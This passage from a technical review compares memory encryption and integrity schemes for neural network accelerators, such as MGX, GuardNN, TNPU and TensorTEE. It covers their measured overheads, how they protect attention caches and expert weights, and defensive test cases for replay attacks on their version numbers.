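GuardNN's text gives its average overhead as "1.05%" for inference and "1.07%" for training, but the percent signs are mistakes. The numbers are multiples of the unprotected run time. Hua and colleagues' comparison table lists a factor of 1.05 for the VGG network, and the text gives the same overhead as 5%. The same column lists 1.61 for a protected CPU, which the text describes as more than 60% slower. In simulation, the encryption-only version took 1.04 times as long as the unprotected one for inference and 1.05 times as long for training, so the MACs added only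 one or two percentage points.

*SeDA* reports drops in speed, which the table lists as the equivalent increases in run time. For example, a 22.04% drop in speed is a 28% increase in run time, which is consistent with the 30% increase in memory traffic in the same test.

Shrivastava and Sarangi found that TNPU was 22% slower than an unprotected accelerator and that Seculator achieved a 15.6% speedup over TNPU. These figures imply that Seculator's run time is 5.5% longer than the unprotected accelerator's if "slower" refers to run time, or 11% longer if it refers to speed.

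Xuan and colleagues report that their design adds 0.12% to memory traffic on a large accelerator and 0.03% on a small one. Its predecessor, *SeDA*, had published the same two figures and the same slowdowns a year earlier, so the later paper does not independently confirm them. Its new results are for energy, where memory accesses used less than 1.6% extra, compared with 12.9% for MGX with 64-byte blocks on the small accelerator. The advertised energy improvement of 87.6% is the reduction in this extra energy, while total memory energy falls by only about 10%.

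TNPU's end-to-end overhead, 6.4% and 5.6%, is lower than its overhead on the accelerator alone. Lee and colleagues included the CPU's work and the transfer of the weights for a single request, which also lengthened the unprotected run. On small accelerators, TNPU's advantage over the tree grew from 10.0% to 13.3% when three accelerators shared the memory and caches.

### How much derived version numbers contribute

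Hua and colleagues tested MGX's derived version numbers and its larger authentication blocks separately:

| MGX variant | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Larger authentication blocks only | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Derived version numbers only | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Both | 1.032 | 1.047 |

Derived version numbers help more than larger blocks in this test, but neither is enough alone.

*SeDA*'s tests give a different picture because they also include a tree that protects 512 bytes at a time. Converted to run time, the results for the large accelerator are:

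| Version numbers | 64-byte protection | 512-byte protection |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in DRAM with a tree | 28% longer | 9.3% longer |
| Derived from the schedule | 12.3% longer | 4.5% longer |

Larger units alone remove two-thirds of the tree's overhead here. Larger units help less in MGX's test, probably because only the MACs cover more data there, while each 64-byte line still has its own version number. A designer who doesn't want to trust a compiler with version numbers could therefore keep a tree, use larger units and accept a slowdown of perhaps 9%.

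*SeDA* claims an improvement of more than 12%, but the same table shows that this is relative to MGX with 64-byte blocks. The improvement is at most 4.5% over MGX with the 512-byte blocks it normally uses.

### Why Seculator's authors measured much higher overheads

Shrivastava and Sarangi measured GuardNN at 44% slower than no protection and TNPU at 22% slower. Both slowdowns are far larger than those reported in the designs' own papers. GuardNN was also slower than the integrity tree, which was 32% slower than no protection.

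For GuardNN, the main reasons are the block size and the lack of a cache. Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated it with 64-byte blocks instead of 512-byte ones, and without a MAC cache, so every data read or write required another memory access for its MAC. If DRAM delivered a whole 64-byte line for each 8-byte MAC, the traffic would double. In their simulation, GuardNN had 40% more traffic than Seculator. The tree had an 8 KB MAC cache, which explains how it could beat GuardNN even though it also had to fetch version numbers.

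This does not fairly test GuardNN as Hua and colleagues designed it. Even a buffer for a single line of MACs would help, because the accelerator can use one line for eight neighboring blocks when it reads them in order.

Both groups tested TNPU with 64-byte blocks and an 8 KB MAC cache, so the difference between their results must have another cause. Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated a 240 KB on-chip buffer and four-byte values, while Lee and colleagues' small accelerator had a 480 KB buffer and two-byte values. The first buffer could hold only a quarter as many values, which means smaller tiles and more DRAM accesses.

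The order of the tiles also differed. Shrivastava and Sarangi used Timeloop to find the best schedule for each layer without protection. With those schedules, about 35% of accesses missed the MAC cache. A sequential read would miss once in eight blocks, or 12.5% of the time, so the accelerator used only about three MACs from each line before the cache evicted it. In Lee and colleagues' test, total traffic rose by 12.3%, close to what sequential reads would cause. The workloads also differed, with five image classifiers in one test and 14 varied networks in the other.

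Nobody has repeated the experiment varying these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the gap each one explains. The evidence is fairly consistent for accelerators that mostly read in order. With derived version numbers and 64-byte blocks, the MGX variant, TNPU and *SeDA*'s version of MGX all had inference overheads of about 8% to 12%. With 512-byte blocks, the range is about 3% to 5%. Shrivastava and Sarangi's result for TNPU suggests that these ranges may not hold for schedules that jump around in memory.

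This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because all the groups relied on SCALE-Sim, including Shrivastava and Sarangi, who used it to validate their own simulator. The original SCALE-Sim lacked connections between layers, so Lee and colleagues had to add them. If the other simulations treated layers separately, they may not have counted the unneeded data that large blocks bring in when two layers use different tiles. MGX's training result also leaves out the weight updates, which SCALE-Sim could not simulate. These updates read and write every weight but do little arithmetic, so memory overhead may matter more for them.

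### From simulation to hardware

GuardNN's prototype is the best hardware test of derived version numbers in this group. Hua and colleagues added encryption, a version number generator and a microcontroller to CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from Xilinx. They tested eight configurations with different precision and numbers of arithmetic units. For ResNet at 8-bit precision, the overhead rose from 1.2% to 2.4% as the number of arithmetic units grew from 128 to 1,024, since a faster accelerator needs data sooner. The prototype has no MACs, so these figures exclude the overhead of integrity protection. A remote user also could not verify which circuit the FPGA was running, so they present the prototype mainly as a functional demonstration.

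The prototype also has overheads outside the memory system, which Hua and colleagues call negligible. Setting up a session takes 23.1 ms, and importing the weights takes between 2.2 and 43.3 ms. Signing one result takes 4.8 ms on the microcontroller, longer than the 4 ms the fastest 8-bit configuration takes to process an AlexNet image, so the signing time is not negligible for a user who wants a signature for every image. Signing a batch of results together would solve this.

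The other designs rest more heavily on simulation:

- **MGX:** Hua and colleagues simulated the neural network version. They describe how to add it to CHaiDNN but report no such prototype.
- **TNPU:** Lee and colleagues simulated the accelerator and estimated the protection hardware at 0.036 mm², or 0.035% of a Samsung phone chip. This includes three AES engines and the MAC cache.
- **Seculator:** Shrivastava and Sarangi designed the AES, hash and version number circuits down to a 28-nanometer layout and scaled the area to 8 nanometers. The run times come from simulation, not from their later FPGA prototype.
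- ***SeDA* and its successor:** run times, traffic, area and power all come from simulation.

Chip makers have also built protection into accelerators. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes ITX, experimental extensions in Graphcore's GC200 chip that remove the need to trust the host CPU. Tests on the chip found small overheads when training large models. NVIDIA advertises third-generation confidential computing for Rubin, with a trusted execution environment that covers a whole rack. The term "confidential computing" does not by itself mean that a chip encrypts its high-bandwidth memory or detects replay. A buyer who needs either can ask the manufacturer whether data in that memory has MACs and where their version numbers come from.

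## Handling models whose memory writes are not fixed in advance

Most of the overheads measured so far come from networks whose memory accesses a compiler can list before the run. Many current models don't fit that description. A recommendation model looks up different table rows for every user, a pruned network skips some of its outputs, and a language model on a busy server writes to memory as requests arrive. Version numbers depend only on writes, so some of these cases are much easier than others:

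| Departure from the schedule | Example | Effect on version numbers | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads at unpredictable addresses | embedding tables, expert weights | none | authentication blocks no larger than one lookup |
| Writes that may not happen | dynamic pruning | gaps, which are harmless | a record of which tiles are current |
| Writes whose time or place depends on requests | attention cache of a language model | the schedule no longer determines them | extra state that an attacker cannot roll back |

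MGX handles the first two cases with its existing version numbers. For less regular cases, Hua and colleagues note that the control processor can keep additional state, or scheduling software in the host's TEE can supply it.

### Reading a few rows of a large table

Recommendation models use embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each user or product. The tables' version number is constant, so it is easy to handle. MGX authenticates most data in 512-byte blocks, but that size is a problem for these tables, so it goes back to 64-byte blocks for them.

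Suppose a row takes up 128 bytes and DRAM delivers 64 bytes at a time. With 64-byte blocks, the chip reads the row and one line of MACs, 192 bytes in total. With 512-byte blocks, it reads a whole block and a line of MACs, 576 bytes in total. Even with the small blocks, the MACs add 50% to the data read instead of the usual 12.5%, because the chip uses only two of the eight MACs in the line.

Longer reads waste less memory traffic. Hua and colleagues also simulated a genome alignment accelerator, which fetches stretches of DNA sequence from effectively random locations. Protection using derived version numbers and small authentication blocks increased memory traffic by 12.5% and run time by 4%. An integrity tree increased them by 34% and 14%, respectively.

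A single MAC for a whole layer doesn't work for an embedding table, because the chip would have to read every row to check that MAC.

Training a recommendation model is harder to protect than inference because each step updates only the embedding table rows that the current batch used. If the kernel incremented one version number for the whole table, it would later read an unchanged row with the wrong number, and the MAC check would fail. The table therefore needs a version number for each row. For ten million rows, 8-byte version numbers take up 80 MB, too much to store on most chips, so they would have to be kept in DRAM and protected by an integrity tree. Hua and colleagues tested their recommendation model only for inference.

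### Choosing experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A small router network picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The expert weights are constant during inference, so they can share one version number. Experts are large, so their authentication blocks can be too, as long as no block spans two experts. A single MAC can cover a whole expert but not the whole model, because the accelerator skips most of the model's weights and would have to read them all to check it.

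The experts' inputs and outputs are less regular. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) describes how routing produces irregular memory accesses and tensors whose shapes change at run time, both of which neural accelerators handle poorly. The paper's method fits these tensors into fixed shapes.

Fixed shapes would also help with version numbers. Suppose each expert has a buffer with room for 32 tokens, and 20 arrive. The kernel can give the whole buffer one new version number, write 20 rows once each and skip the other 12, so skipped writes are the only irregularity that routing causes. If more than 32 tokens arrive, the rest need another buffer or a second pass with a higher version number.

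During training, an expert that receives no tokens may keep its old weights, so the kernel needs a version number for each expert instead of one for the whole network. For 60 layers of 64 experts, 8-byte version numbers take up 30 KB.

Encryption does not hide which experts the accelerator reads, so someone who observes the memory addresses may learn something about the text. GuardNN's argument for leaving out MACs also no longer holds.

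### Tiles that pruning leaves out

As Hua and colleagues point out, dynamic pruning can remove memory accesses from the schedule but never adds any. The kernel writes the remaining tiles with the layer's usual version number, and the next layer reads only those tiles. In this example, the numbers consist of the image count and the layer number, and the accelerator prunes tile 2 of the fifth image:

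```
tile:              1       2       3       4
image 4 writes:  (4,3)   (4,3)   (4,3)   (4,3)
image 5 writes:  (5,3)    --     (5,3)   (5,3)
```

Tile 2 still holds data from image 4. If the next layer reads it with (5,3), the MAC check fails even though nobody has attacked the memory. Without MACs, the layer would compute with noise. The next layer therefore needs a list of which tiles are current, which takes one bit per tile. The list can be stored on the chip, or in DRAM with the same protection as a feature map.

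If the accelerator did without the list and treated any tile that failed its check as pruned, filling it with zeros, an attacker could erase any tile by flipping one of its bits.

Hua and colleagues emulated MGX in software with several pruning methods, including three compressed formats that store only the nonzero values. The usual version numbers worked in every case. This test confirms that reads and writes match, but it doesn't measure the overhead of protection. Because compressed tiles vary in length, the kernel has to pad each one to the end of an authentication block so that no two tiles share a block.

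### The attention cache of a language model

Each attention layer of a language model stores two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value, in the attention cache, usually called the KV cache. The model reads them again when it processes later tokens. It first fills the cache by processing the whole prompt (prefill), then adds to it one token at a time as it generates the answer (decode).

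A server handles many requests at once, and the length of each answer is not known in advance. According to *Does Execution Require Target KV Fidelity?* (2026), modern serving engines commonly divide the cache into fixed-size pages. A block table lists which physical pages hold each request's tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 16 tokens as a typical page size. Pages go to whichever request needs one next. *Minima-KV* (2026) also converts pages between number formats according to their age and memory pressure, and reuses a page after its last reference is gone.

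No compiler can list these writes in advance. But every page passes through an allocator, which can count how often it hands the page out. The following figures are an illustration, for a model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads (groups of numbers that the model processes in parallel), each with 128 two-byte numbers:

```
per token:  32 layers x 2 x 8 heads x 128 x 2 bytes  = 128 KiB
per page:   16 tokens x 128 KiB                      = 2 MiB
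pool:       40 GiB / 2 MiB                           = 20,480 pages

8-byte VN per page:      20,480 x 8 bytes            = 160 KiB
7-byte VN per 64 bytes:  (40 GiB / 64) x 7 bytes     = 4.7 GB
```

A 160 KiB table fits on a large accelerator's chip, so it needs no integrity tree. The general method needs 4.7 GB, which would have to be stored in DRAM and protected by an integrity tree.

The chip must increase a page's version number each time the page is reallocated. Otherwise the new request's tokens would reuse the old request's encryption pads, and an attacker could put the old user's tokens back into the new user's conversation. Within one allocation, the page's 16 tokens can share a version number because the model writes each token once, to its own addresses.

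That last condition can fail in speculative decoding, where a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. If the server stores the proposals in the cache and then rejects some, it overwrites the rejected tokens' places within the same page. The chip would then need either a number for each token's place, which takes up 2.5 MiB in this example, or enough room to hold proposals until the large model accepts them.

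### When one authentication block covers two tokens

Sharing a number across a page is also unsafe if an authentication block contains parts of two tokens. In the example, one head's key takes up 256 bytes. If the page stores all of a token's heads together, the token's keys for one layer fill 2 KiB, so each 512-byte block holds data from only one token. If the page groups the data by head, neighboring 256-byte pieces belong to different tokens, so each 512-byte block holds data from two.

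Suppose tokens 5 and 6 share a block in a page with version number 7. K5 and K6 are their keys, and V1 and V2 are the two ciphertexts:

```
token 5 arrives:  V1 encrypts (K5, zeros)   MAC1 = H_K(V1 || address || 7)
token 6 arrives:  V2 encrypts (K5, K6)      MAC2 = H_K(V2 || address || 7)
```

An attacker who saved V1 and MAC1 can put them back after token 6 arrives. The page's number is still 7, so the check passes, and the model reads zeros in place of K6. By doing the same to the keys and values in every layer, the attacker can erase the cache's entry for that token, and might target a word like "not" in an instruction.

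Confidentiality fails too, as it does with misaligned tiles, because the XOR of the two ciphertexts' second halves is K6 itself.

The simplest fix is to store the heads of each token together, so that no block covers two tokens. With an 8-byte MAC for each 512-byte block, the pool's MACs then take up 640 MiB. If the attention hardware needs the other layout, the chip can include the number of filled places in the version number. It writes the block first with (7,1) and then with (7,2), encrypting K5 again the second time. For reads, it calculates the count from the request's length, so the length must come from trusted state. Keeping every half-filled block on the chip also works but takes up to 128 KiB per request, or 12.5 MiB for 100 requests.

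*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) avoids half-filled pages in another way. Its software computes a digest once a page is full and checks the digest whenever another request reuses the page. If the check fails, the server discards the page and recomputes it from the prompt, which takes far less work than restarting. But the method leaves the newest tokens unprotected and does not check a page each time the model reads it. The authors knew of no earlier run-time integrity check for cached keys and values, which suggests that the problem is new to serving software.

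### Shared pages and the block table

Requests that begin with the same instructions can share the pages that hold those instructions. Reading a shared page is harmless, but writing to it affects every request that uses it. The MAC will still be valid because the chip itself made the write.

*KVGuard* (2026) describes such a case, in which a request with read-only permission for a shared page still writes the data for the word "job" to that page. KVGuard is a software checker that records each page's owner and which of its entries hold initialized data. It checks every cache access against these records.

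A chip could keep the same information beside its version numbers. A 4-byte owner field and a 16-bit map of filled places would add 120 KiB in the example. The chip could then refuse a write to a shared page, or a second write to the same place, before the encryption engine reuses a pad. Enforcing these rules in hardware would be safer than relying on the serving software, which changes often.

The block table also needs protection. *BlockJack* (2026) notes that vLLM, a widely used serving engine, keeps it in host memory or GPU memory, depending on the version and hardware. An attacker who changes an entry can direct one user's request to another user's page. A MAC over the data, the physical address and the page's number does not detect this, because the page is genuine and up to date. The chip can keep the table in its own memory (about 80 KiB here, at 4 bytes per page, if requests share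 no pages), or include the request and the token's position in the MAC.

VEILKV, a defense for stored caches presented in *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also binds data to its owner. It stores a public prefix once and ties each request's private remainder to the owner, a single-use request number, and a key version. In tests it rejected all 493,640 altered or mismatched inputs before they reached the model. It suits caches that a server moves to other storage. Its trusted software checks the data before handing it to the model, so anything in the accelerator's DRAM after that point still needs hardware protection.

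### Coarser counters under a smaller tree

When nothing on the chip can predict writes or count them in large units, the hardware can still store a counter for each piece of memory. Lee, Na and colleagues (2022) reduce the overhead of these counters in *Tunable Memory Protection for Secure Neural Processing Units*. The same group designed TNPU, but here the hardware increments the counters on every write and the software doesn't supply any.

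Each counter covers 64 to 512 bytes. The user runs each model with several sizes beforehand and keeps the fastest size. Of the 14 networks tested, five ran fastest with 512 bytes and two, including a transformer, with 64.

The integrity tree covers only the memory that one protected task uses. A full tree for 4 GB of memory has six levels, and the per-task trees had 40.9% fewer levels on average. Pages that the accelerator only reads use the fixed counter value 1, so they need no counter lookups.

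In simulation, the overhead fell from 21.5% to 5.1%. The smaller tree contributed most, cutting run time by 8.9%, while the adjustable counters cut it by 3.5%. The resulting overhead is close to that of designs without a tree, and the method does not require trusting a compiler's version numbers. However, the simulated accelerator was small, and the method assumes that the accelerator always moves a whole piece at once. If a language model appended 256 bytes that filled only half of a 512-byte piece, the accelerator would have to read, check and re-encrypt the other half.

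### Detecting tensors while the program runs

Training a large model often uses both an accelerator and a CPU. The accelerator computes the gradients, and the CPU, which has more memory, updates the weights. Han, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *TensorTEE* that SGX-like protection slowed the CPU's part by a factor of up to 3.7. They also argue that training software splits and merges tensors in too many ways for programmers to supply version numbers by hand, as SoftVN requires.

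TensorTEE's CPU hardware looks for tensors itself:

1. When a program reads four lines at regular intervals and all four have the same stored version number, the hardware creates a table entry for a possible tensor.
2. When a read falls just past the end of the entry, the hardware assumes the same number and starts decrypting. Meanwhile it fetches the stored number, and if the two match, it extends the entry.
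3. Reads inside the entry use its number, without fetching anything from the tree.
4. During an update, a bitmap records each line that the program writes. The entry's number rises only after every line has changed exactly once. If the program breaks this pattern, the hardware discards the entry and returns to the stored numbers.

A wrong guess therefore adds delay but does not weaken security, because the stored numbers and their tree remain in place, whereas MGX has no comparable fallback.

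On the accelerator, TensorTEE keeps one MAC per tensor and computes with the data before the integrity check finishes. It marks every result that depends on unchecked data and blocks transfers to the CPU until the marks clear. It checks instructions immediately, as usual.

The CPU and the accelerator also share a key and the same tensor format, so they can exchange ciphertext without decrypting and re-encrypting it. Transfers took up 12% of training time in an unprotected system and 53% in one that used SGX on the CPU and MGX on the accelerator. In simulation, TensorTEE trained language models 4.0 times as fast as the system with SGX and MGX, and 2.1% slower than the unprotected system.

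TensorTEE's automatic detection applies only to the CPU's memory. The accelerator still relies on one version number per tensor, so TensorTEE does not handle an attention cache that fills as requests arrive.

### SecNPU for language-model inference

SecNPU, by Peng and colleagues, moves the checks from the CPU to a separate accelerator card. The card has separate 32 KB caches for counters, MACs and pads, and eight engines that together compute the MAC of a 512-byte block.

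The compiler often rearranges the weights as the model is loaded onto the card, so that the accelerator can fetch them in order. Pads and MACs depend on addresses, so the ones the CPU computed no longer match once the weights move. SecNPU keeps a table that maps each block's new position to its original address. If the second block of weights ends up in fourth place, the card looks up the block's original address and uses it to compute the pad and MAC. Blocks can be 1 MB, so the table stays short.

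Peng and colleagues also move the transfer of MACs and counters into the prefill phase, which does a lot of arithmetic and leaves memory bandwidth unused. Reusing the CPU's MACs and counters made startup 1.14 times as fast as in their version of TensorTEE, and overlapping the transfer with prefill raised this to 1.61 times. Across ten language models, SecNPU ran 1.51 times as fast as a version of TNPU and 1.22 times as fast as the version of TensorTEE. It took 13.3% longer than running without protection.

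The comparison with TensorTEE is doubtful because Peng and colleagues model TensorTEE as sending its integrity checks to the CPU, while Han and colleagues describe those checks as part of the accelerator. The 13.3% figure is a better measure of SecNPU's own overhead.

The checks on the initial data finish only after prefill, so the card should hold back the first token until they pass. The paper describes a cache for counters but no integrity tree or other way to confirm that counters outside the cache are current. Without such a check, an attacker could replay an old counter with its data and MAC.

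### Interrupting a task

An accelerator that serves several programs may have to stop one partway through a layer. It then saves the contents of its on-chip buffers, its place in the loops and its version numbers. The place in the loops matters because one tile of a matrix may already be at version n+2 while the next is still at version n+1.

Saving the buffers adds writes that the schedule did not contain, so these writes need their own version numbers. MGX leaves one of its four data-type codes, 11, unused. A designer could assign it to saved tasks and follow it with a count of interruptions. The count has to stay on the chip while the task waits. If it went to DRAM with everything else, an attacker could restore an earlier saved state and roll back all of the task's version numbers at once. At 8 bytes each, the counts for 1,000 waiting tasks take up 8 KB.

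Saving and restoring is slow if it happens often. Feng and colleagues measured an overhead of more than 25% when the accelerator cleared its on-chip memory between individual operations. Their sNPU instead marks each line of that memory as belonging to protected or ordinary work, so data from both can stay on the chip. The mark does not separate two protected tasks from each other, so sNPU relies on a small trusted program to check their memory for overlaps.

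Phones have the same need, since protected and ordinary apps share one accelerator. Wang (2026) identifies the lack of an efficient and secure way to time-share it as one of the main obstacles to protected language models. *FlexServe* (2026) presents a system for switching the accelerator quickly between protected and ordinary use, and describes its design as compatible with mixture-of-experts models.

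### Several users in one memory

Like SoftVN, TensorTEE gives each enclave its own key, so two users' programs can use the same version numbers without repeating a pad. It also saves and restores its table of tensors when the CPU switches between enclaves. Lee, Na and colleagues give each protected task its own tree, and the accelerator loads the tree's location into a register when the task starts.

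If each user has a separate key, users cannot share pages in an attention cache, because one user's key cannot decrypt a page encrypted under another's. A server can instead encrypt public prefixes under a common key and everything else under the user's own key, a division similar to VEILKV's. Trusted software has to decide which prefixes are public so that private text is never encrypted under the common key.

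A server that runs out of pages may also drop a waiting request's cache and recompute it later. This is safe if the chip raises a page's number on every allocation. A design that used request numbers instead of page numbers would not need the 160 KiB table, but a resumed request might receive the same pages and write to them again under the same number, so it would need a new number each time it resumes.

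## Testing a design for replay

A replay succeeds when the old MAC still matches. This happens if the chip reads a block with the same key, address and version number it once used to write different data. A reviewer can look for such repeats first in normal operation, then around faults, updates and restarts, which the network's schedule doesn't cover.

For each case, the reviewer notes what the attacker restores, which version number the chip uses for the read, and whether the MAC check fails.

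### An old tile restored during a run

In the tiled matrix multiplication, MGX's kernel writes a partial sum of C1 with version number n+1 and the finished tile with n+2. The attacker saves the partial sum and puts it back before the next layer reads C1:

```
restored:     partial sum of C1, with its MACs for n+1
number used:  n+2
MAC check:    fails
```

The chip computes each MAC with the number n+2, and a restored 64-bit MAC has a 1 in 2^64 chance of matching. Repeating the same replay doesn't help, because the same data and number give the same mismatch every time.

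An integrity tree would also reject the tile, though with more memory traffic. In their security argument for MGX, Hua and colleagues assume that the kernel never reuses a version number at the same address. A tree doesn't depend on software to prevent this reuse.

Other replays in normal operation fail for similar reasons. A feature map from an earlier image has a lower input count, and data from an earlier session has a MAC made with a different key. A derived version number would also expose writes dropped in the DDRop attack, because the chip already uses the newer number.

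Half-filled attention cache blocks need a separate test because they can reuse a version number. Layer-wide checks also need a separate test because they detect a replay only after the accelerator has used the data.

The checker proposed for MGX kernels can find the weaker cases below if it keeps its record of past writes until the chip changes its keys, even through faults, model updates, restarts and restored sessions.

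### A layer rerun after a fault

Suppose layer 13 writes its output for image 5 with the number (5,13). The accelerator detects a fault, and the kernel runs the layer again with the same number.

```
restored:     layer 13's output from the first attempt, with its MACs
number used:  (5,13)
MAC check:    passes
```

This is harmless if both attempts computed the same values, because they then wrote the same ciphertext. The values differ if a fault in the arithmetic units corrupted the first attempt. They can also differ in training, where some methods switch off random parts of the network at each step.

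Layer-wide checks make the problem worse if the layer MACs are in DRAM. An attacker can alter layer 13's input, wait for the check to fail, and let the second attempt succeed. If the attacker then restores the first attempt's output and layer MAC, the accelerator accepts the corrupted result. Seculator's on-chip totals would prevent this even if the version numbers repeated, because the totals depend on the data itself.

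The second attempt therefore needs higher numbers, which also prevent it from repeating pads. A kernel with a running count can continue counting, but one that combines an input count with a layer number has no spare number for a second attempt at layer 13. The simplest solution in that case is to restart the whole image under the next input count.

GuardNN increases its write counter with every `Forward`, so a rerun automatically gets a new number. The extra `Forward` also changes the signed record, and the user has to be prepared to accept the changed record. TNPU's application gets a new number if it increments the table entry before every write, but it loses this protection if it recovers from the fault by loading an earlier copy of the table.

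### New weights under an old number

A server may keep one session open for months and replace the model during that time. Suppose the kernel loads the new weights at the same addresses and leaves VN_W at 1:

```
restored:     last month's weights, with their MACs for VN_W = 1
number used:  VN_W = 1
MAC check:    passes
```

An attacker can restore only the last layer, which produces a mixture of two models that the owner has never tested. The pads also repeat, so anyone who recorded both sets of encrypted weights can compute the XOR of the old and new values and see which weights changed.

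In GuardNN, the `SetWeight` instruction raises the weight counter, so the host can't skip the update. MGX leaves this step to the kernel, and TNPU leaves it to the application that writes the weights.

Partial updates are easy to get wrong. If the owner replaces only the last of 20 layers and the kernel keeps one version number for all the weights, raising that number to 2 makes the other 19 layers fail their checks, because their MACs were computed with 1. A developer could hide the error by leaving the number at 1, and every functional test would then pass. The correct fix is to give the last layer its own number or to rewrite all the weights with the new one.

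A direct test is to load model A, save the DRAM contents, load model B at the same addresses, and restore A's weights and MACs. The next inference should fail.

### Counters that restart under the same key

After a restart, the version numbers may begin at zero again. If the keys haven't changed, data from before the restart becomes valid again:

```
restored:     layer 3's output for the first image before the restart
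number used:  (1,3), for the first image after the restart
MAC check:    passes
```

The network then continues with features from a different image, which might belong to another customer. The pads repeat too.

MGX and GuardNN avoid this by changing keys for each session, but later engineering changes could reintroduce the danger. A product team might keep the keys after a crash or while the device sleeps, to avoid encrypting many gigabytes of weights again, and the counters must then survive too. A team could also keep the weights' keys and VN_W but choose new keys for the features.

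Changing only the encryption key leaves replay undetected. The MAC covers the ciphertext, so old data would still pass the check if the MAC key stayed the same. It would then decrypt to noise, and the network would compute a meaningless result with no error reported.

A reviewer can test in the lab whether the key and version numbers repeat after a restart by running the same model on the same input before and after it and comparing the raw DRAM contents. With counter-mode encryption, identical ciphertext means that both have repeated. TNPU's ciphertext doesn't depend on the version number, so for TNPU the reviewer should also compare the MACs.

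### A saved session restored

A system may save a session to disk and continue it later. The saved state includes the version numbers and keys, which the chip encrypts and authenticates before they leave. An attacker keeps Monday's copy and presents it again after Tuesday's save:

```
restored:     Monday's saved state and Monday's memory contents
number used:  Monday's number, from the saved state
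MAC check:    passes
```

If an attacker restores a complete old save, every part is genuine and consistent with the rest, so the integrity checks pass. An integrity tree would have the same problem if the system saved its root along with everything else. To detect the replay, the chip needs something the attacker can't restore, such as a count of saves in its own permanent memory. A remote user could also keep the latest count and send it when the session resumes.

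Rolling back the session also makes the chip reuse Tuesday's version numbers for its next writes. Using a new memory key at every restore prevents repeated encryption pads, but the chip still continues from Monday's state.

A training job may return to an earlier state intentionally. Suppose a job saves its weights at step 1,000, crashes at step 1,400 and resumes from the saved copy under the same keys. It then uses version numbers 1,001 to 1,400 for its weights a second time. If it reads the training data in a different order, the new weights differ from those of the first run, and an attacker can swap in the old ones. The user should therefore specify which copy to load, and the chip should load it under new keys.

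The MGX and TNPU papers don't discuss saved sessions, and GuardNN has no instruction for saving one. A product that adds saved sessions needs its own security analysis.

### When GuardNN's host supplies an old read counter

GuardNN's host supplies only the read counter for features. The accelerator supplies `CTR_IN` and `CTR_W` itself, so the host's choice affects only some replays:

| Attacker restores | Number the accelerator uses | MAC check |
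|---|---|---|
| weights from before an update | current `CTR_W` | fails |
| features of an earlier input | current `CTR_IN` and any read counter | fails |
| earlier features of the same input | current `CTR_IN` and the correct read counter | fails |
| earlier features of the same input | current `CTR_IN` and the old read counter | passes |

For example, the compiler may place layer 3's output where layer 1's used to be. While processing input 5, the accelerator writes layer 1's output with counter values (5,1) and later overwrites it with layer 3's output, using (5,3). If the attacker then restores layer 1's output and the host sets the read counter to 1, the MAC matches and layer 4 computes with layer 1's features instead of layer 3's.

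The signed instruction record exposes this attack. If the host sets the read counter to 3, the instructions look correct but the MAC check fails. If it sets the counter to 1, the MAC check passes, but the instruction hash includes the 1 and no longer matches the hash the user expects. Hua and colleagues say that the user can detect any change to the instruction sequence, though they don't work through this attack.

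The result depends on several conditions:

- The user has turned on integrity protection. Without it, there are neither MACs nor hashes, and the old features decrypt correctly.
- The hash covers the instruction that sets the read counter, including its operands, as well as the instructions that compute layers.
- The user's own list of instructions has the right read counters. If the user copies a wrong list from the host, the hashes match. Running the version number checker on the list would find the mistake.
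- A failed MAC check prevents the accelerator from signing the output.

Even then, the user learns of the attack only after the output exists, because `SignOutput` comes after `ExportOutput`. Software that acts on the result before checking the signature may do harm in the meantime. The host can also choose not to request a signature, so the user has to treat a missing one as a failure.

The replay gives a hostile host little new power, because the host also chooses the addresses. It can already run layer 4 on any feature map still in memory, without restoring anything. The instruction record is the defense against both attacks.

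A small change would let GuardNN stop the attack before releasing the output. The user would send the expected instruction hash at the start of the session, and `ExportOutput` would work only if the accelerator's own hash matched. This would also suit users whose software can't wait for a separate signature.

### TNPU without the CPU's integrity tree

TNPU's version numbers are in a table in DRAM, so an attacker can try to restore the table along with the data:

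```
restored:          an old tile, its MACs and the old version table
number used:       the old number, from the restored table
with a tree:       the check on the table fails
without a tree:    every check passes
```

The CPU's cache often holds the small table, but this is weak protection because a hostile operating system can force data out of the cache. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEE.fail* to observe the memory traffic of Intel's server enclaves.

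Lee and colleagues knew that the server version of SGX lacks such a tree. They say their idea doesn't strictly depend on SGX, but any replacement must keep the table fresh.

Current server processors don't offer this. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare the guarantees of the main CPU designs. TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA are the Intel, AMD and Arm technologies for protecting whole virtual machines:

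| Memory protection | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|
| original SGX | yes | yes |
| server SGX | no | no |
| Intel TDX | yes | no |
| AMD SEV-SNP | no | no |
| Arm CCA | no | no |

Intel likewise states in its 2026 documentation that neither the logical nor the cryptographic integrity mode of TDX protects against physical replay. Such documents need careful reading. For example, Kodalapura, of Intel, lists mitigations against "Software replay attacks" among TDX's objectives, but that term excludes attacks that change the memory directly. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for Intel's and AMD's encryption without counters.

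AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. The DDRop results from September 2026 show that replay still works against SEV-SNP. TNPU would therefore lose its freshness guarantee on a current Intel or AMD server.

Phones are closer to the hardware that Lee and colleagues had in mind, and at least one manufacturer, Apple, still uses an integrity tree. The tree protects the memory of the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and its root is in on-chip memory. Since the A14 and M1 chips, the Secure Enclave has also had a second memory key for data shared with the Secure Neural Engine. Apple's design shows that a tree over a small region is practical in a consumer product, but the Secure Enclave isn't open to ordinary applications, so an app couldn't keep its version table there.

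A hardware-managed table on the accelerator's chip would remove most of the dependence. The application would still run in CPU memory that an attacker can roll back, so it might repeat or skip a step.

### Physical attacks on commercial memory encryption

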